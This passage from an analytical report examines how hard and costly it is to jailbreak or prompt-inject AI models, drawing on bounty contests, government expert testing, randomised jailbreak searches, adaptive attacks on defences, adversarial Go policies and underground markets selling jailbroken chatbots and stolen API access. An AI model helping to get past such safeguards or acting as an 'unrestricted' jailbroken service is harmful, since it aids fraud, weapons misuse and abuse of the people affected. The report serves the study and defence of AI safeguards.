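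A successful attack on the strongest model is worth much more to a developer than one on a weak model, but counting successes treats them as equal. The 2025 contest had prizes for the number of successful attacks and for speed, which favoured many quick attacks. It also had prizes for being the first to break a model, which gave players a reason to attack difficult targets. Small changes in scoring can redirect effort in odd ways. For example, the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge.

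Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper limit for single-message attacks, since players could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off their extra filters. But the figures are an upper limit only for attackers who search no harder than these players did, and a better-paid team might have beaten Opus in some of the remaining 24 scenarios. The contest also didn't test attacks in which the attacker sends several messages and adapts them to what the agent does.

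In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a prompt-injection contest worth $300,000, its largest yet. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that players in the first contest, in 2024, could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have become more robust since then, and it takes more technical skill to attack agents, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Larger prizes may be needed just to keep the same amount of skilled effort.

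### Where players stop

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studies a ten-day capture-the-flag contest, in which players break prepared targets for points. The bug-bounty company HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran the contest in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks. These players typically took about 19 minutes from opening their first task to their first success.

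Of the 217 active players, 98% solved the introductory task, and 61% solved the hardest of the next nine. Only 34% solved the last task, which required players to get private performance reviews out of an AI system in several steps. Almost half tried it and failed, and 22% never opened it.

Skill varied widely among the active players. Of the 124 who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last one, while only one of the other 93 did. The median active player solved ten tasks, so the elite was not small, although Bozdemir and colleagues describe an elite and a long tail of weaker players. There was a sharper division between the active players and the 287 registrants who solved nothing, many of whom may never have tried.

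The contest's difficulty ratings make the results less reassuring for defenders. The organisers rated the first ten tasks easy and the last one medium, so the study shows that most players stop at medium difficulty, but not how many would get past a hard safeguard.

The study also suggests that players find it easier to manipulate a model's judgement than to extract secrets from it. Success rates averaged 82.5% for manipulation and 74.6% for extraction. However, only two tasks involved manipulation, and the extraction tasks included the difficult final one. Without that task, the gap shrinks to about five percentage points.

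Many participants in other contests also had no success. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that only 35 of the 163 registered teams broke any of the 44 defences, despite 137,063 attempts in total. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) examined Crucible, a website with AI security challenges, where 41% of users never solved one. Users spent a median of 22 minutes on the challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't. If a flaw takes ten hours to find on average, someone who gives up after 42 minutes has about a 7% chance of finding it.

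### Why hobbyists do it

Money explains little of this effort. Players in the 2025 Gray Swan contest averaged about 900 attempts each. Even at one attempt a minute, that is 15 hours of work for an average of $86, or less than $6 an hour. The best players earned much more, and most presumably earned nothing.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with dozens of people who attack language models. They were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models could do. The player who went after a universal jailbreak at DEF CON fits this description. The player, a software developer for a British government department, had travelled from Scotland, was drawn to the "malicious uses" category by a love of mischief, and went home "hooked" on bounties.

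People who search for fun will try things that no employer would think of paying for. They are less likely to do the dull parts, such as running one prompt hundreds of times to measure how often it works. Farley did that only after the organisers made it a condition of the larger payments. Hobbyists who want attention also have reason to look for failures that make a good screenshot, such as a chatbot praising a dictator, over less entertaining ones that may be more dangerous, such as an agent leaking one customer record in a thousand.

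Wanting attention also affects what hobbyists disclose. In July 2026 the jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have a technique that works on all leading models. The claim is untested, and outsiders can't check it without seeing the technique. If someone outside any paid programme has such a technique, publishing it brings attention but helps developers block it. Reporting it privately also helps developers, and may bring neither money nor fame. Announcing it without details brings some attention while the technique keeps working, but someone with a much weaker technique could make the same announcement. Contest players can't withhold the techniques they use, because the organisers record every attempt.

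### What short searches miss

A large crowd can make up for short sessions when finding a flaw takes a single lucky idea, but does much worse when it takes several steps that build on each other.

If a flaw takes 20 hours to find on average, one person working for 40 hours has an 86% chance of finding it. A crowd of 2,244 people with 50 minutes each would search for a total of 1,870 hours and be practically certain to find it.

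Now suppose a different flaw also takes 20 hours to find on average, but the search has four steps that average five hours each, and a person must finish each step before starting the next. The person with 40 hours now has a 96% chance of finding it. Each member of the crowd has only 50 minutes to complete all four steps, and has about a 0.003% chance of doing so. The chance that anyone in the crowd succeeds is only 6%, even though the crowd spends 47 times as many hours as the lone searcher.

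This assumes that the players are equally skilled and don't share their progress. If they could pass on each completed step, they would do much better as a group. But players competing for prizes have a reason to keep a half-finished attack to themselves.

Longer contests help, but the organisers still decide which targets exist and when an attack counts. A contest in a simulated environment can't reward someone for spending six months befriending an employee, or $50,000 on computing power. Flaws that require that much time or money may be rare, but contest results provide almost no evidence about how common they are.

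### What a crowd notices

Companies reasonably reply to these objections that their own experts tend to think alike. At DEF CON in 2023, Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't do red-teaming on that scale internally and needs people with different backgrounds. That was his opinion, but the event produced some examples that support it. A German doctoral student noticed that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. The leader of an arts organisation in Tulsa asked about one of Oklahoma's founders and got a flattering answer that left out his role in passing racist laws, an omission that someone who didn't know the state's history could have missed.

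Research on ordinary software suggests that experience affects what people find. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including both independent hackers and employed software testers. The two groups followed similar processes but got different results, largely because their experience had given them different knowledge of the systems. Professionals with the same training and employer may therefore share blind spots. In Bozdemir and colleagues' contest, some teams solved the final task without using a feature that the designers had expected them to need.

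But a large crowd contains fewer productive searchers than its size suggests. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, each of the four most widely applicable attack templates came from a single person. CyberScoop's *Hacker vs. machine at DEF CON* mentions an earlier collection of attacks in which about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the material. If a few people find most of the important flaws, adding another thousand players achieves little unless one of them is exceptional.

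Organisers can't easily tell in advance who will be good at attacking models. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who would have been an unlikely hire for a security team. Gray Swan now invites top players to join its paid testing work, and has added beginners' challenges and certificates. Fredrikson believes an undergraduate without a technical background can still become competent fairly quickly. But setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than typing into a chat window, and this may put off people like the lawyer before they discover they are good at it.

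## How much more do expert teams find?

AISI, the British government's testing institute, employs experts who attack AI models full-time. They found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models gave forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

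Because the experts always succeed, AISI compares safeguards by how much expert time each success takes. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

AISI's experts spent those 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the later model required a new one. AISI's figure excludes the time someone had spent inventing the public attack. The comparison shows that an old attack was no longer enough, but it doesn't show that inventing a new one had become 40 times harder. It also covers only two models, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

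Seven hours is still far less than the 3,000 hours that bounty hunters spent on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers without claiming the prize. Skill probably explains part of this gap. But the two groups attacked different safeguards and had to meet different standards of success, and government testers often get details of the safeguards that outsiders don't. Nobody has published a test in which both groups attacked the same system on equal terms.

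### Differences between companies

The time an expert needs also depends on who made the model. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said the latest models from some companies took his team about 30 minutes and those from others about five hours. Models that anyone can download are about 15 times easier to break than those companies keep on their own servers, according to a summary of Davies's talk.

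More capable models are not much harder to break. In data from the 2025 Gray Swan contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI attributes the rest mainly to how much work companies put into building and testing safeguards, and to which models they choose to protect. An attacker who needs help from only one model can therefore avoid the company whose safeguards take five hours to break and target a competitor whose safeguards take half an hour.

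AISI's results from 2026 are similar. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. If four people worked on this, as in another session the reporter watched, it took up to 24 hours of labour. The institute pays staff other than senior leaders up to about $195,000 a year, or roughly $108 an hour for 1,800 hours of work, so the jailbreak would have cost at most about $2,600 in wages. But the team also had custom software that could send a model thousands of automated prompts, and an outsider would have to build or buy something similar.

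OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of high-end chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before launching the model in July 2026. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million of computing. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI then blocked those attacks, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

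AISI's experts evidently searched in places that the automated search had not covered. That doesn't mean a few hours of their time are worth more than $1 million of computing, since the automated search may have found many jailbreaks that OpenAI fixed before AISI could come across them.

### An expert against random choice

Measuring the value of skill requires giving skilled and unskilled searchers the same materials. The research organisation FAR.AI came close to this in July 2026, in the tests for *AI Security Leaderboard*. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

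The researchers tried all 1,500 combinations on four models, using requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they began with eight requests in each subject. Combinations that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the new requests went on to the full set of 72. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on at least 75% of the full set.

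| Model | Finds in 1,000 random tries | Finds in 500 expert tries | Average cost of a find by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each subject |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each subject |

Per try, the expert found about 12 times as many jailbreaks as random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini, random search needed about 56 tries to find each jailbreak, while the expert needed about two. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more subjects, which made them more useful to an attacker.

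An attacker hardly needs the expert on these two models, though. Random search finds a universal jailbreak for $278 or less, and saving most of that sum is little reason to hire a specialist or spend years becoming one. Skill could matter much more on the two models where random search found nothing, but the expert found nothing on them either.

### What the $58 pays for

The cost estimates assume that an attacker tries the combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100 requests to check that it is reliable. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. Skipping the eight-request check would make finding a reliable combination about five to 11 times as expensive, depending on the model and subject.

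The $58 covers only what the model's owner charges for answering the prompts. *AI Security Leaderboard* assumes that the attacker already has the researchers' tools: the collected techniques and the software for combining them and grading the answers. If building these tools took one person a month, or 160 hours at $100 an hour, the first jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost about $16,000. The $58 also leaves out the cost of replacing accounts if the owner notices the attack and closes them.

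For this reason, the researchers present the figures as a comparison between models for anyone without their tools, not as prices. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts because it stayed the same when the researchers varied assumptions such as how many requests a jailbreak has to work on.

### What finding nothing can show

If 1,000 random tries find nothing, the same rule used for failed searches measured in hours gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is still 300,000, so the tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with a very large number of working combinations.

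For the expert's 500 tries, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.6%. But this applies only to how often that red-teamer's choices work, and another red-teamer might choose better. The 500 combinations also weren't tailored to any model or subject.

The grading may also have hidden some successful jailbreaks. People checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the grading software had missed about 24% of the successful attempts. If that rate held for all answers, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the software missed a third, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average and fail.

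The misses can't have been spread that evenly, since ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. But the misses may help explain why no combination passed in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They probably don't explain the results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because people found no missed successes among the sample's 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models.

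The most important limitation is that the tests excluded attacks that adjust to the model's replies. *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models, but they were too expensive to run on so many combinations. If one AISI expert spent ten hours on a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, it cost about $1,000 in labour, far less than the $14,200 minimum for random search in a single subject. AISI attacked pre-launch versions and OpenAI fixed what AISI found, so the two figures are for different safeguards. But they suggest that the minimum cost of one method of attack can be much higher than the actual cost of another.

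### Better aim or new flaws?

Experts could find more flaws because they waste fewer attempts, or because they find flaws that other people never would. A developer can make up for less efficient attempts by running more tests, but more tests of the same kind won't reveal the flaws that only experts would find.

FAR.AI's researchers concluded that their expert was better at choosing techniques. The expert mainly avoided those that did nothing or made an attack worse. The researchers compared how often random and expert attacks succeeded in each of the five subjects on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across these ten pairs of figures, random and expert attacks nearly always did well in the same subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order.

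This is evidence against the idea that skill reveals new kinds of flaw, but it is weaker than it looks because the correlation compares subjects rather than flaws. Two attackers can succeed on the same subjects by exploiting different flaws. For example, if a company protects its model poorly against requests about explosives, almost any method will work well on that subject.

The expert also had little opportunity to find anything new. Both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so the expert could combine them better but not add to them. The expert had to spread the 500 combinations evenly over 23 basic approaches, including unpromising ones.

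### Defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested how 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection performed when attackers could choose their own approach. Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had generally tested them with fixed collections of old attacks or with standard attack software that they hadn't adapted to the defence.

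The researchers used adaptive attacks, designed for each defence, and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. In one case, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96%. Knowing how a defence works also helped. Automated search broke one defence 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with a full description.

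They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, but beat every challenge. The researchers could compare people with software in 29 scenarios.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 0% |
| Automated search, up to 800 tries per scenario | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
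| All participants together | 100% |

The comparison favours the participants as a group, since up to 500 people tried each scenario while the software had only one run. Two other people who tried all 29 scenarios did worse than the software. The group's advantage therefore came largely from its many different members, who could succeed where others failed. The group was also cheap, since the prizes averaged less than $40 per participant. For these targets, a varied crowd was at least as good as a well-equipped team's automated search.

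The flaws that the defences' developers missed were fairly easy to find. When automated search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence. The developers could have run that many, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain their low figures. Someone who invents a defence gains more from a paper that reports success than from breaking their own work, and may stop testing early without intending to mislead. Habit may be another reason, since reusing old collections of attacks had become normal in the field.

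It is less clear that the attackers found new kinds of flaw. The automated search tried many strategies, but the researchers noticed no completely new ones. It mostly adapted known ideas to a particular target, which FAR.AI's test didn't allow. The defences were also mainly research projects, and few came close to the layered safeguards around a model such as Fable 5.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

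The board game Go provides a much clearer example of a new kind of flaw. Since about 2016, programs have played it better than any human, and one of the strongest, KataGo, is free to download. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2022 by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

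The new program didn't play Go well, but it beat KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo badly misjudged. The researchers trained the program with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Professionals and amateurs had played against such programs and studied their moves for years, apparently without noticing this weakness. They wanted to improve their own Go, so they had little reason to look for strange positions that would never come up in a good game.

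Once the flaw was known, it was easy to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked to some extent on other leading Go programs, although the researchers had trained their attacking program only against KataGo.

KataGo's developers then trained it on positions it had misjudged. In 2024 a team including several of the same researchers tested this fix, a more thorough version of it, and a program with a different internal design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but the team could still beat each one by training a new opponent against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the fixes had stopped particular versions of the attack without removing the underlying flaw.

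A Go program is an easier target than a chatbot in some ways. The researchers could run KataGo on their own machines and play as many games as they liked unobserved, and every game had a clear winner. Someone attacking a chatbot on a company's servers can't search in private, and it can be hard to tell whether an answer would really help with a crime. But the KataGo example shows that a system can perform extremely well in ordinary use for years and still have a flaw that someone can find by training an opponent to look for it.

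### What a jailbreak is worth

A jailbreak is of little use if the jailbroken model gives bad answers. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, because it has to deal with complicated instructions as well as the question. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". In earlier studies, it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90% of a model's performance, depending on the jailbreak.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how much 28 jailbreaks lowered the scores of five Anthropic models on five sets of biology and science questions. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Opus 4.6, the most capable of the five, lost 7.7% when it was allowed to think for as long as possible. Scores fell more on questions that require reasoning than on those that require only knowledge.

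On four of the five models, one of the jailbreaks that reduced performance least came from AISI, whose researchers are among the best-equipped searchers. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. On three models, these jailbreaks got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's filters, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its score. Some elaborate jailbreaks in the collection got 52% to 92% of requests past the filters, but they reduced the models' performance by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the filters.

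A small loss on single questions can become a large one in a long task. Suppose a model would normally complete every step of a 20-step job, and all the steps have to go right. If a jailbreak makes it fail 2% of the steps, it finishes the job 67% of the time; at 7.7%, it finishes only 20% of the time. An attacker with such a job would pay considerably more for AISI's technique than for an average jailbreak, even if both got past the filters.

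There is still little evidence on long tasks. In a preliminary test, a few of the 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agent task by 40% on average. By contrast, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 supported long hacking tasks and appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill, according to Penligent. The results may differ because AISI's jailbreaks were better, or because the models and tasks were different.

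Anthropic's staff ran the study on the company's own models, using harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. They expect the pattern to hold for other companies' models but haven't tested this. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers it obtained were correct, so some of the 385 expert jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 may be much less useful to an attacker than others.

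## What is bought and sold in the market for jailbroken AI?

The simplest product is the jailbreak itself, a piece of text that the buyer pastes into an ordinary chatbot. Sellers also offer access to other people's paid accounts and subscriptions to "uncensored" chatbots, which supply a model along with the jailbreak. All of these sellers compete with hobbyists who give jailbreaks away.

### The first services

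In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues made the first systematic study of this trade. They searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services from 11 sellers. Prices ranged from about $5 to $199 a month.

The researchers obtained nine services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing. None of the nine had its own model. Two were just jailbreak prompts, and the other seven ran on models that somebody else had built.

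| Service | Price | Model behind it | Requests for malicious code that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a downloadable model (inferred) | 21% |
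| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% |

Price was a poor indicator of quality. Three services ran on the same GPT-3.5, and the cheapest was by far the best. Code that compiles may still be useless. The researchers asked the services for attacks on two specific known flaws and got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked.

WormGPT, the most notorious service, took in $28,325 in 84 payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023. This total covers payments to only two cryptocurrency addresses, so the true figure may be higher. At $100 an hour, the recorded sum would pay for about 280 hours of searching for flaws if the seller had no other costs. The seller had little reason to search, since at least some customers paid and received nothing.

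By March 2024 only four of the nine services still worked. Three had closed because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on.

### What investigators found behind later services

Later sellers have often claimed that they built their own models. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a $300-a-month service whose creator makes this claim. But when investigators have managed to examine such services, they have found that they run on well-known models.

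| Service | Price | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A "WormGPT" advertised in October 2024 | Subscription | Mixtral, a downloadable model from Mistral |
| A "WormGPT" advertised in February 2025 | Subscription | xAI's Grok |
| Kriminal, 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok |
| Luciferus, 2026 | $22 to $75 a month | Probably Qwen, a downloadable model from Alibaba |
| An unnamed service whose code leaked | Not published | A downloadable model from Mistral |

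Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* reports that the security company Cato Networks identified the models behind the two WormGPTs, which share only a name with the original. The identification of Qwen is the weakest, because the security company Sophos made it with low confidence, according to *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026).

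Across both tables, investigators have named the model behind 12 services. Four ran on downloadable models, and three on old OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. Only the other five, which used GPT-3.5 or Grok, had to get past the trained refusals of a model on a company's own servers. These services advertised openly enough for researchers to find them, and more careful sellers may have something better.

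ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code of Kriminal's website listed Grok as the main model, and that the chatbot identified itself as Grok when asked. Kriminal's seller, however, told customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The website's code also mentioned Anthropic's Claude, but Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that nothing else confirmed that Kriminal used it.

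The site claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If these unverified figures are right, the average user had sent about eight messages. At the advertised 10 cents each, the messages would have cost $1,840 in total.

The leaked code gives a better idea of how many people pay. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) summarises a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, which found that about 200 of the service's 4,000-plus registered users had bought access. The seller had instructed the model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions, and it mostly retold public articles about computer security. The advertised automatic scanning and virus-writing features didn't exist.

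### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

Someone who steals access to an AI model can sell it far below the official price. In September 2026 an analyst at Google said that underground sellers offered access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). At that discount, a $200-a-month subscription would cost $6. Some sellers replace an account for free if the AI company closes it. Free replacement weakens one of the main defences of a hosted model, since closing accounts is supposed to make searching for jailbreaks expensive.

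Sellers can offer AI access below its normal price by using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, because the victims pay for the usage. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) summarises Google's findings on these thefts. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes that it runs on stolen keys.

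Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how such a business can work. In December 2024 the company sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft then named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025).

According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' publicly exposed keys. "Creators" wrote tools to bypass the safeguards of Microsoft's AI service, and "providers" adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. The users mainly made sexual images, many of celebrities. Microsoft made these allegations as a plaintiff, though it could see much of the activity on its own systems.

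After the seizure, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy server that used stolen keys to pass on requests from more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the email's writer had an obvious interest in making someone else's role look important.

Some people buy unofficial access to AI models with no intention of committing a crime. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines resellers who offer discounted access to leading models, including in countries that the AI companies don't serve, and attributes part of the demand to researchers and students who can't afford the official prices. Some customers don't get the model they paid for.

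### Why the prices say little about value

In a 2009 paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio asked why criminals in online chat rooms sold stolen bank and card details for a small fraction of their apparent value. A thief who could easily empty a $2,000 account would not sell its password for $10, so the details must have been hard to turn into money, or the seller was cheating the buyer.

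Herley and Florêncio describe these chat rooms as a "lemon market", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. If a working jailbreak is worth $1,000 to a buyer but half the sellers are cheats, the buyer should pay at most $500. Anyone who needs $600 to cover the cost of finding a real jailbreak will then stay out of the market, which raises the proportion of cheats, so buyers should offer even less. They conclude that organised criminals avoid the problem by dealing with people they trust, leaving the open market to newcomers and those who cheat them.

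Jailbreaks are awkward to sell because a buyer who sees the text no longer needs to pay for it. Selling subscriptions to a jailbroken chatbot partly solves this, because customers can try the chatbot without seeing the jailbreak. But the jailbreak may not stay hidden for long. Lin and colleagues recovered the concealed prompts of 54 of 55 free services, and ThreatDown's researchers got Kriminal's chatbot to output its full instructions by asking for them.

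A jailbreak loses its value when the developer blocks it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to July 2026. Since late 2024, forum users have complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots are hard to find and usually last only a few days or a week. Selling a jailbreak to more people probably shortens its life, because the developer has more chances to notice it.

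Advertised prices can be almost arbitrary. Luciferus cost $35 to $75 a month on a hacking forum and $22 to $47 on its own website. SC Media's *Cybercriminals sell modified AI on BreachForums* mentions jailbroken tools offered for up to $5,000, but that isn't evidence that anybody paid that much.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that price changes could help measure safeguards. In 2023 one forum user was selling fake nude images of real people for $1 each, and such prices should rise if safeguards improve. But prices could fall if a rival model lost its safeguards, so they would measure the safeguards of the least protected model available rather than those of any particular model.

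### When an easier model will do

Even an honest seller with a working jailbreak can charge only for its advantage over the alternatives. Suppose a jailbreak of the best-protected model would raise a fraudster's income by $1,000 a month. If there were no alternative, 200 fraudsters would pay up to $200,000 a month in total. If the jailbreak worked for a week, the seller could earn about $47,000, enough to pay for 470 hours of searching for jailbreaks at $100 an hour.

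Now suppose a free, downloadable model would raise the same fraudster's income by $900. The jailbreak is then worth only $100, so a week of sales brings in about $4,700 and pays for 47 hours of searching. A flaw that takes 200 hours to find would be worth looking for in the first case but not in the second. The protected model is equally flawed in both cases, but it will probably look safer in the second because nobody has a reason to find the flaw.

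Sellers and users seem to favor models that are easy to jailbreak or that stay jailbroken. Luciferus's seller advertises it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, and Sophos notes that a model with no safeguards doesn't depend on a jailbreak that could be patched. Kriminal uses Grok, and a later version of Grok was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Forum users said the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than American models, and many turned to jailbreaks for downloadable models. These jailbreaks keep working because no company can update the user's copy.

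Hughes and colleagues also found that many criminals don't need a jailbreak, because they mostly want help with ordinary programming, which any chatbot will give them. Interest in chatbots made for criminals has declined since early 2024. People who appeared to be the developers of one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

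But forum users complained that downloadable models were slower and much less useful, and the Positive Technologies study estimates that such models take 5 to 13 months to match the leading ones on hacking tasks. Someone who needs the newest abilities sooner has to jailbreak a protected model. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that Cato Networks found a hacker selling a service based on a jailbreak of Claude. Hughes and colleagues also saw more scams involving fake access to Claude in 2026. Many of the victims presumably wanted Claude for ordinary programming, so the scams are better evidence of demand for cheap accounts than for jailbreaks.

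### Role-play and unpaid searching

Much of the demand for uncensored AI comes from people who want to chat with fictional characters, often about sex. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. People had downloaded 25 of them more than a million times each. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was an ordinary Mistral model that came without a filter, so most of its users may have had no interest in forbidden content.

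Role-play applications can earn more than the criminal services. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If half the users paid, it would have earned about $140,000 a month, roughly five times what WormGPT earned in almost two months. Some role-play is criminal too. Researchers found applications that offered sexual content involving children.

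Most people who remove safeguards from downloadable models and publish the results seem to do it without pay, and criminals can use these models for free. Experienced users on three underground forums also shared scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for WormGPT. A seller who charges $100 a month therefore competes with thousands of free products.

This unpaid searching covers some safeguards more thoroughly than others. Someone who wants a chatbot to stay in character through a long erotic story will learn a lot about its safeguards against sexual content, but won't notice whether it gives correct answers about chemistry. A large role-play community could therefore find most of the easy ways around one safeguard and hardly test another on the same model.

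### Does anyone buy jailbreaks the way brokers buy phone exploits?

There is no public evidence that any broker buys AI jailbreaks and resells them to governments, as Crowdfense and Operation Zero do with phone exploits. Hughes and colleagues read thousands of forum discussions and describe people sharing jailbreaks, asking for them and reselling accounts, but no such broker. Their data come from forums anyone can join, so the study would miss private deals, where Herley and Florêncio would expect the valuable goods to be sold.

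A broker might not bother dealing in jailbreaks because they are easy to copy, providers can quickly block them on hosted models, and many customers could use a different model instead.

As far as outsiders can tell, AI developers pay the most for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's top reward of $35,000 is more than WormGPT is known to have earned in total. For phone exploits, by contrast, brokers advertise prices several times what Apple pays. A government that badly wanted help from the best model might pay much more than $35,000 for a jailbreak, or it could hire its own experts, and it could do either without publishing a price.

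Brokers may have more use for prompt injections, because a reliable way to hijack a popular AI assistant could give a spy access to other people's messages and files. Governments already buy phone exploits to get this kind of access.

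## What have attackers with much to gain done to AI systems?

Criminals attacked AI systems for money long before anyone sold a jailbreak. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns partly from users marking messages as spam or legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on fighting abuse, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping to make the filter less accurate. Google saw at least four large attempts like this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

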